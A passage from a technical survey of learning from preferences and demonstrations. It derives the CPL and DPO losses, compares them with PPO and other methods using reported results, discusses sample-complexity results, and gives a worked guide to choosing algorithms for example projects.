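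*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to know, or be able to estimate, the advantage of each action. It proposes an intermediate model in which people only need to understand what the policy they are judging is likely to do next. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. At the hospital, asking doctors which treatment went better would invite judgments of outcomes, while asking which was the better decision would fit the regret model.

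### From regret to the CPL loss

SAC's best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. Under this maximum-entropy objective, $V^*$ is exactly the quantity that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp(\mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, substituted this into the regret model. If $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the rejected one, let

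$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

CPL then minimises

$$L_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{\exp S(\sigma^+)}{\exp S(\sigma^+) + \exp S(\sigma^-)}.$$

The formula contains only the policy's probabilities for recorded actions, so training needs no reward, value function or dynamics. In the main robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues used the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one as the log-probability. Training therefore moves the policy's actions towards those in preferred clips, as cloning does, but also away from those in rejected clips.

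If a judge prefers safe trips to short ones 99.9 per cent of the time, the loss at $\alpha = 1$ is lowest when the policy chooses "safe" 99.9 per cent of the time. Hejna and colleagues prove more generally that CPL recovers the best policy from unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. CPL also removes one ambiguity of reward learning, where adding a constant to every reward can leave the comparisons unchanged. A policy's log-probabilities can't all be shifted by a constant because the probabilities must sum to 1.

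The result can be badly wrong if people judge by outcome. Suppose the judge always picks the trip that earned more, so it prefers "short" whenever the short trip succeeds, which is 60 per cent of the time. The loss includes the decision to take the short route but not how the trip ended. CPL would choose "short" 60 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 1$, and 98 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the main robot experiments.

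### Why CPL needs a regulariser

With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a state has three actions and the dataset compares only the first two, each of which wins half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same CPL loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the first two actions are equally likely in both. But the second policy takes the third action 80% of the time, even though the dataset has no comparisons involving it.

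Hejna and colleagues fix this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\log \frac{\exp S(\sigma^+)}{\exp S(\sigma^+) + \exp\big(\lambda S(\sigma^-)\big)}$$

Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount now lowers the loss, so training pushes the policy towards recorded actions. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. CQL's penalty has the same purpose.

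They also cloned the recorded behaviour before training on the comparisons. This improved the results on some tasks and made them worse on others.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model, the best policy is again

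$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for text, but the formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is an implicit reward:

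$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \mathrm{logistic}\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big).$$

DPO weights each update by how wrong the implicit rewards are. If the preferred response's implicit reward is already 3 higher than the other's, the update has a weight of 0.05, and if it is 3 lower, the weight is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate and produce poor text.

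DPO's result depends on the reference policy and on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy produces the first of two responses 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, and people prefer the first 75 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the first response rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so DPO's best policy produces it 43 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, that share rises to 99.99 per cent.

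The version in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* omits the reference policy. In the example, it would give 75 per cent at $\beta = 1$, as if both responses had been equally likely at the start. The paper also uses $\beta$ inconsistently. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy favour high rewards more strongly in its formula for the best policy, but less strongly in its loss. Anyone implementing DPO should therefore use Rafailov and colleagues' formula.

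### DPO as one-step CPL

DPO is the special case of CPL in which each segment is a single decision and both segments start from the same state. The prompt is the state and the whole response is one action. The episode then ends, so no later value remains to count, and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

Because $V^*(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels, and the regret model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the advantage equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and substituting this gives the DPO loss.

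The result also holds when each token is a separate action. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the return and regret models agree whenever two segments have the same start, run to the end of the episode and involve no randomness. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so for single responses it doesn't matter which of the two models describes people better.

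A conversation is different because the user's replies are unpredictable. Hejna and colleagues suggest using CPL for whole conversations, although they knew of no suitable comparison dataset. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models for another reason, arguing that people judge a response against better ones they can imagine.

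### CPL on MetaWorld

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open a drawer or press a button. They recorded 2,500 episodes per task from partly trained SAC policies, whose success rates ranged from 16 to 60 per cent, and cut the episodes into 64-step clips. The labels were synthetic, based on each clip's regret, which they computed using the values of an expert SAC agent trained until it always succeeded.

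They compared CPL with three other methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning cloned all the clips and then only the preferred ones.
- Preference IQL (P-IQL) fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained a policy on it offline with implicit Q-learning.
- PPO used a learned reward with a KL penalty, as in RLHF, and took 3.84 million additional steps in the simulator.

Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates were:

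| Data | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot states, every pair of 2,500 clips | 51.3% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 66.6% |
| Robot states, 10,000 pairs from 20,000 clips | 51.4% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 67.9% |
| Images, every pair of 2,500 clips | 53.3% | 61.5% | – | 64.5% |
| Images, 10,000 pairs from 20,000 clips | 53.9% | 64.9% | – | 65.4% |

CPL had the highest average in every row, but its lead over P-IQL almost disappeared when training used images and fewer comparisons per clip. CPL also beat policies that cloned only the best 5 or 10 per cent of episodes by true reward, so it did more than copy the best behaviour in the data. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, because CPL trained one network with 2.1 million parameters while P-IQL's networks had 9.6 million in total.

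PPO did worse on average than CPL, even though it had about 25 times as much data in the first row. Hejna and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning PPO and found it very sensitive to the size of the KL penalty. The result therefore shows how hard PPO can be to use on such tasks, but it is weaker evidence that practice doesn't help.

The synthetic labels followed the regret model, as CPL assumes. This did not obviously put P-IQL at a disadvantage, since a reward model fitted to such labels approximates the advantage, which has the same best policy as the true reward. But the labels were difficult to produce. Even with the expert's networks available, several methods of estimating regret that should agree in theory gave different results. A person watching short clips would probably find regret even harder to estimate.

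### CPL with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also used real comparisons, 100 for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset from D4RL. Preference Transformer fits a more elaborate reward model than P-IQL does and then applies implicit Q-learning:

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
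| hopper-medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best method on one dataset and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the poor result came from labels that didn't follow the regret model, because one person had made them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but it shows how much CPL depends on how people answer. CPL also needed more labels than the person had provided, so the researchers trained a model to predict which of two whole clips the person would prefer, and used its predictions to label many more pairs. This was a learned model of human preferences, though not a reward model in the usual sense, because it didn't score individual actions.

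*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends CPL to tasks where a preferred clip may be unsafe. Its method, PreSa, adds a reference policy to CPL and trains on separate labels of whether each clip is safe. In two simulated driving tasks with human labels, 85 per cent of PreSa's trips were safe, compared with 77 per cent for plain CPL trained on overall preferences and 63 per cent for a method with learned reward and cost models. The researchers evaluated only ten trips per method across three training runs, so the gap between PreSa and CPL could easily be chance.

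### Does the preference row fit?

The published table lists CPL and DPO in the preference-based RL row, which has ticks for external dynamics and a learned reward. Neither algorithm needs the dynamics for training, and neither fits a separate reward model. Based on their inputs alone, both belong in a row for offline learning from preferences, which the table lacks.

The tick for a learned reward is easier to defend. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent every reward that the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish. After training, anyone with the trained and reference models can use their log-ratio to score a new response. Sun and van der Schaar therefore count DPO as a form of inverse RL. CPL's log-probabilities are less useful as a reward because they measure advantage, which depends on the dynamics of the environment where the behaviour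 took place.

The tick for dynamics is defensible only if the row describes the setting rather than the methods used in it, as with behaviour cloning in the imitation learning row. For text, the tick is also accurate, because the dynamics are known whether or not DPO uses them. But it would mislead the hospital, which could use CPL without a simulator.

Researchers also disagree about whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", while *OffSeeker* (2026) calls it an offline RL method. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the confusion to DPO's use of a classification loss and proposes a framework that covers both DPO and PPO. Much of the disagreement is about what "reinforcement learning" means, because DPO has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't optimize it by trial and error.

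### DPO compared with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO by training models to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO had better information in that case, so its lower score suggests a problem with optimisation.

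GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent.

The dialogue test had no useful PPO baseline, because the public PPO model the researchers tried did no better than its base model. They instead compared DPO with using a learned reward to pick the best of 128 responses, and DPO did about as well or better. None of their models had more than 6 billion parameters.

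Later results were more favourable to PPO. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cites two 2024 studies in which RLHF with well-tuned PPO could beat DPO, though it still recommends DPO because it is stable and needs less tuning. The two studies' results agree with Swamy and colleagues' finding that online RLHF tends to do better in practice, even though the two approaches can be equivalent in theory. DPO is a sensible first choice for a team with a fixed set of comparisons and little time for tuning, but the early results don't show that it gives the better final model.

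### Fresh responses for DPO

During training, the policy may start to write responses unlike any in the dataset. Online DPO addresses this by generating new pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new pair.
4. The policy takes a DPO step on the new pairs, and the loop starts again.

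This adds back the rollouts and the reward model that ordinary DPO avoids, although a person or an external test could do the scoring instead of the reward model.

In theory, fresh responses can greatly reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that if a learner sees comparisons of only the original model's responses, the number it needs grows in the worst case with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Halving the error then takes four times as many comparisons. The paper proves that on-policy DPO needs exponentially fewer if each batch is large enough.

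*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) also found a large benefit from online DPO, in an experiment on protein structure prediction. It gave online and offline DPO equal numbers of evaluations and measured how closely the predicted structures matched the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 evaluations, the two scored about the same. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many evaluations it had. The experiment covered only one protein, and the scores came from an external evaluation, not a learned reward.

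*CroCo* (2026), which tunes language models on their own responses, found by contrast that online DPO did worse than offline DPO when a separate reward model scored the responses. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Offline DPO used the same kind of model only once, to label the dataset. So fresh responses seem to help most when their labels are reliable.

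Comparisons of a learner's own outputs can't show it behaviour it never produces, so *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does.

A single round of rollouts may be a good compromise when repeated rollouts are expensive, as they are for agents that research questions online. To train such agents, *OffSeeker* had a fine-tuned agent make several attempts at each task and paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. It then ran DPO on these pairs without any further rollouts.

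## The cases side by side: what each used, and how to choose

Choosing a method requires knowing what each algorithm uses during training, which the table below lists for the main cases. In the dynamics column, "rollouts" means the learner runs its policy in an environment, and "known" means the transition rule is fully known, as it is for text. The last column shows where this table differs from the one published in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

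| Algorithm | Dynamics | Reward | Recorded behaviour | Comparisons | Expert to query | Difference from the published table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | rollouts | external | none | none | no | none |
| SAC | rollouts | external | none | none | no | none |
| CQL | none | logged labels | transitions of any quality | none | no | needs reward labels, which have no column |
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | demonstrations with actions | none | no | ignores inputs ticked in its rows |
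| DAgger | rollouts | none | demonstrations with actions | none | yes | not listed |
| GAIL | rollouts | learned, but not reusable | demonstrations with actions | none | no | marked as having no learned reward |
| AIRL | rollouts | learned | demonstrations with actions | none | no | none |
| DQfD | rollouts | external, plus logged labels | demonstrations with actions, sometimes poor | none | no | needs reward labels, which have no column |
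| AlphaStar | rollouts | external | replays by skilled players | none | no | none |
| DeepSeek-R1, first two stages | known | external (answer checks) | worked examples | none | no | not listed |
| Christiano and colleagues | rollouts | learned | none | throughout training | no | none |
| T-REX | rollouts | learned | states only, often poor | before training | no | none |
| InstructGPT | known | learned | demonstrations | mostly before training | no | also uses demonstrations |
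| DPO | none | implicit | none beyond the compared responses | before training | no | ignores the dynamics, fits no separate reward |
| CPL | none | none | clips with actions, often poor | before training | no | ignores the dynamics, fits no separate reward |

Sun and van der Schaar's table lists cloning, DPO and CPL under settings that permit more than these methods use. This is reasonable because the first column is headed "Problem Settings" and the last "Examples Solvers", and a solver may ignore some of what its setting permits. However, CQL, DQfD and DAgger need something that no column lists. This is a more serious problem for someone choosing a method, who can leave a simulator unused but can't train without a required input.

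### Turning one input into another

A missing input doesn't always rule a method out, because a team can sometimes make it from something else. Each conversion depends on an assumption:

| From | To | Examples | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| demonstrations | reward | AIRL | the expert is close to optimal for some reward, and the learner knows or can sample the dynamics |
| comparisons | reward | T-REX, InstructGPT | a known rule links rewards to choices, and the comparisons cover the behaviour the new policy will show |
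| log | dynamics model | Dreamer 4, offline inverse RL | the log covers the states and actions the new policy will use |
| reward | comparisons | synthetic labels, online DPO | the reward is right about both behaviours |
| one score per episode | reward for each step | offline RL from outcomes | the score is the sum of the step rewards |

The rule assumed to link rewards to choices can change which route is better. Suppose a judge prefers a lucky short trip to a safe one 85 per cent of the time, and a safe trip to a fall 95 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fall loses 1.7 times as much as a lucky trip gains, relative to a safe trip. "Short" fails four times in ten, so it is the worse route whenever this ratio is above 1.5. But if the chance of winning rose in a straight line with the difference in reward, the same percentages would give a ratio of 1.3, and "short" would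 be the better route. Comparing lucky trips directly with falls would hardly help to tell the two rules apart, because the lucky trip would win 99.1 per cent of the time under Bradley–Terry and always under the straight-line rule.

Even with the right rule, a reward can be determined only up to an added constant, so *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of predicted choices instead of rewards.

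Anyone with a reward function can easily produce comparisons by working out which of two behaviours scores higher. Researchers do this mainly to test preference methods without paying people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, simulates both ratings and preferences from the reward in six control tasks. It also points out that a person has to watch two behaviours to give a comparison but only one to give a rating.

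According to *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), you can usually adapt a language model algorithm designed for rewards to use comparisons, or the reverse, by changing only the objective that fits the reward model.

### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

A comparison carries less information than a pair of rewards, so learning from comparisons ought to be harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that in one important respect it isn't. They place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which works like this:

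1. It records one episode of random behaviour as a fixed reference.
2. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new episode, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better the episode is than the reference. If they do, it returns that number without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, people compare the episode with the reference several times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward and removes the functions that no longer fit.

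If the reference were a safe trip, a lucky short trip would win 73 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that rate into a reward difference of 1, which is the true value.

The algorithm needs no more episodes in the environment than it would with a real reward. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complex the reward is, not on how long training lasts. This is a strong result, but it measures the difficulty of learning only in episodes, and the questions are an additional requirement.

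The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward. The rule linking rewards to choices must meet two conditions: it must be known, and the chance of winning must keep rising noticeably as the difference in reward grows. Wang and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify. A judge who never makes mistakes violates the second condition. Step 4 also treats repeated answers about the same pair as independent, which is more realistic with several judges than with one person who remembers their last answer.

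Meeting the condition on the rule can take a great many labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a safe trip loses to a failed short one about once in 178 million comparisons, so no realistic number of labels would be enough to tell whether the difference in reward is 19 or 15. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of questions reflects this difficulty. It becomes about 21,000 times larger if the largest possible difference in reward rises from 5 to 10 and nothing else changes. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) traces this exponential growth to comparisons between responses of very different quality and argues that the solution is to choose better pairs.

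Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, show how much the choice of pairs can help when each episode has one decision. Their algorithm compares two options that both look good but whose difference in reward is uncertain. Over a long run, the main part of its loss no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and they conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct rewards. A smaller part of the loss still has the exponential factor, which may matter early in training. There is some experimental support for longer episodes. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also select informative pairs, and report that a small number of comparisons gave results competitive with reward-based learning.

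Sometimes no reward function fits people's choices, because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues then look for the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. To find it, they treat learning as a game between two copies of the learner. If a reward does exist and the dynamics are deterministic, this policy also has the highest average return, but it may not if outcomes are random. In the walker's world, an error-free judge of outcomes would prefer "short" to "safe" 60 per cent of the time, so "short" would be the von Neumann winner despite its much lower average return.

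### The cost of one label per episode

Comparisons of whole episodes, like final scores, also don't show which step made the difference. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) finds that a learner that can practise can usually make up for this with a manageable number of extra episodes. If a single set of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do, the learner needs at most about $H$ times as many episodes as it would with a reward at every step, and comparisons work about as well as scores.

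They also construct tasks with only two steps and known dynamics where the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward. With a reward at each step, it grows only with the square of that number.

Chen and colleagues' analysis also supports collecting labels during training. A learner that first fits a reward model to the scores and then explores with it can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model. They avoid this by fitting the reward and the action values together.

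Offline learners can't collect more data, so the loss of detail is a bigger problem for them. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that each step earns between 0 and 1 and that the log records only a noisy total for each episode. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. That is a factor of $H$ more than with step-by-step rewards. This holds even with two actions and deterministic dynamics, so the difficulty comes from adding up the rewards. Comparisons give the same dependence on $H$, apart from constants.

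An offline learner may need far more episodes if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that the number needed may then be proportional to $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, or about a million episodes for 20 steps.

### Is inverse RL harder than RL?

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, ask the same question about demonstrations. Because the all-zero reward would be a trivial answer, they try to recover all the rewards that make the expert optimal, using a formula that generates them:

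$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big] - A(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is not an expert action}\}$$

Here $V$ can be any value for each state, and $A$ can be any penalty of zero or more for actions the expert avoids. In the full version, both can also vary with the time step. In the walker's world, values of 8 in state A and 9 in state B, with a penalty of 7 for "short", give the true average rewards of −1, 9 and 1 for the three possible moves. Values of 1 in both states, with a penalty of 0.4, give the rival reward from the earlier example, which pays 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

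The formula needs only the dynamics and the expert's choice of actions. Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm estimates both by counting, then lowers the reward of state–action pairs that rarely appear in the log. Offline RL uses the same pessimism and requires a similar number of episodes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse RL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting.

That conclusion is a little generous. Recovering every possible reward can multiply the number of episodes needed by up to roughly the number of states, although the factor is smaller if only some rewards matter. The proof also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The log must include the expert's choice in each state, or at least show whether the logged action is one the expert might take, and it must cover the policies on which the reward will be used. The result concerns only the amount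 of data needed, so it does not resolve the ambiguity of inverse RL.

### Other ways to sort the field

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, sort methods by what a person's behaviour reveals about the reward. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, with a function $\psi$ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The person chooses option $c$ with probability

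$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. With two clips to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen between letting it carry on and having it stand still for the rest of the episode, so even the off switch provides a comparison.

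This lets a learner infer one reward from several kinds of feedback, but the learner often has to guess what the options were. If the walker's guide had never heard of the short route, a learner that included it among the options would wrongly conclude that the guide disliked it. The scheme also barely addresses whether the learner can practise, and it does not naturally cover CQL, whose rewards are already in the log.

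*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme to compare kinds of feedback. In a small example with five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each one is treated as better than many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons ruled out the most, because people can compare any two behaviours, including bad ones that no expert would demonstrate. Feedback from a single environment left some ambiguity, however much was collected. A team with time for only a few queries should therefore probably ask for demonstrations, if people can give them. A team that expects conditions to change should collect feedback in several environments.

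Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's November 2025 taxonomy covers only imitation. They call imitation explicit when the expert's actions are recorded and implicit when only the states are, and they put inverse RL in a separate category. This mixes two criteria, because the first two categories are defined by their data and inverse RL by its aim. But recording whether the data includes actions is useful, because ordinary cloning can't use data without them, such as a video of a person packing boxes, which shows states but not motor commands. The published table's "behaviour dataset" column omits this distinction.

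### Three meanings of "learning from demonstrations"

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list "learning from demonstration" as another name for imitation learning. Sun and van der Schaar use the term only when the learner also has an external reward, as in DQfD. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, use it for methods that reward the learner for resembling recorded states, and they explicitly exclude behaviour cloning. They acknowledge that researchers often use such terms interchangeably.

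These groups are describing different inputs, so they don't disagree about the facts. The simplest solution is to say "imitation learning" when there is no external reward and "reinforcement learning with demonstrations" when there is one, and to state whether the recordings include actions. Li and colleagues' methods can fall under either name, because a designer may use the reward for resemblance alone or add it to a task reward. Readers who see "learning from demonstrations" in a paper should check whether the learner receives an external reward.

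### Choosing a method

The new table works best as a process of elimination. Cross out every algorithm that needs something the project lacks, unless a conversion can supply it under an assumption the team believes. Among the rest, start with the one that requires the least work and keep it as the baseline for anything more complicated. Three projects illustrate this:

| Project | Dynamics | Reward | Recorded behaviour | Comparisons |
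|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing | log only | outcomes in the records | doctors' decisions | doctors could provide some |
| Warehouse robot | good simulator | success is easy to check | perhaps a few demonstrations | possible |
| Writing assistant | known within one response | none | existing drafts | from users |

**Drug dosing.** The hospital can't let a learner practise on patients, which rules out every algorithm that needs rollouts. The learner could practise on a dynamics model fitted to the records, but the model would be least reliable for the unusual doses that a new policy might try. That leaves cloning, CQL and CPL. Cloning is the baseline, and is probably enough if similar patients nearly always receive the same dose, because the records then contain little evidence about alternatives. If doses vary and the outcomes are known, the hospital can use CQL to look for better doses.

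The form of the outcome affects how easily the learner can use it. The hospital can attach survival to the last transition and give the earlier ones a reward of zero. A single score for a patient's condition over the whole stay is harder to use, because the learner has to infer which hours contributed to it. If the aim is to avoid any dangerous reading, the hospital should keep the hourly readings, because a single tick for "no incidents" would create the all-or-nothing problem that Ren and Xie warn about.

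If the outcomes are unusable, doctors could say which of two past decisions was better, and the hospital could train on their answers with CPL.

None of these methods corrects for missing information. If doctors give higher doses to patients who look worse in ways the records omit, high doses will appear harmful. Before using any learned policy, the hospital would need to have doctors review its advice and then run a careful trial.

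**A warehouse robot.** With a good simulator and a program that checks whether the parcel is in the right place, the obvious choice is PPO, or SAC if the robot has many joints or the simulator is slow. The main risk is that the untrained robot never succeeds. Running many copies in parallel reduces this risk. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 8,192 simulated robots making one attempt each have a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. If one in a million succeeds, the chance is below 1 per cent, and the team should start some attempts with the parcel already in the gripper or collect demonstrations.

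If the robot succeeds but moves clumsily, the team can add a reward for resembling recorded motion. Li and colleagues describe two versions. One compares the robot with a reference recording frame by frame, which reproduces details well but adapts poorly to new situations. The other trains a discriminator on short stretches of movement, as GAIL does with single actions. This version handles varied recordings better but is less stable, and the policy may learn only a few of the recorded movements. If nobody can record the right motion, people can compare clips from the simulator, as they did for the backflip.

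Inverse RL would be wasted effort here unless the team can't say what counts as success.

**A writing assistant.** The company has users' comparisons but no program that can score a draft reliably, so DPO is a sensible start. As users compare the improved model's drafts, the company can train again on the new comparisons. If progress stalls and the team has the skill to tune PPO, it can fit a reward model and follow InstructGPT's procedure.

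Jeon and colleagues' scheme suggests another source of data. When a user edits a draft, they usually prefer the edited version to the original, so each edit is also a comparison. The comparison is less reliable if the user was adding facts the assistant couldn't have known.

The company should also expect users to disagree. Suppose three equally large groups rank a formal, a plain and a playful style as follows:

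- Group 1: formal, plain, playful
- Group 2: plain, playful, formal
- Group 3: playful, formal, plain

Two-thirds of users then prefer formal to plain, two-thirds prefer plain to playful, and two-thirds prefer playful to formal. No single reward fits these preferences, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would score all three styles the same. The von Neumann winner would choose a style at random, giving each user their favourite a third of the time. Including each user's past choices in the state would be better, since the preferences within each group are consistent.
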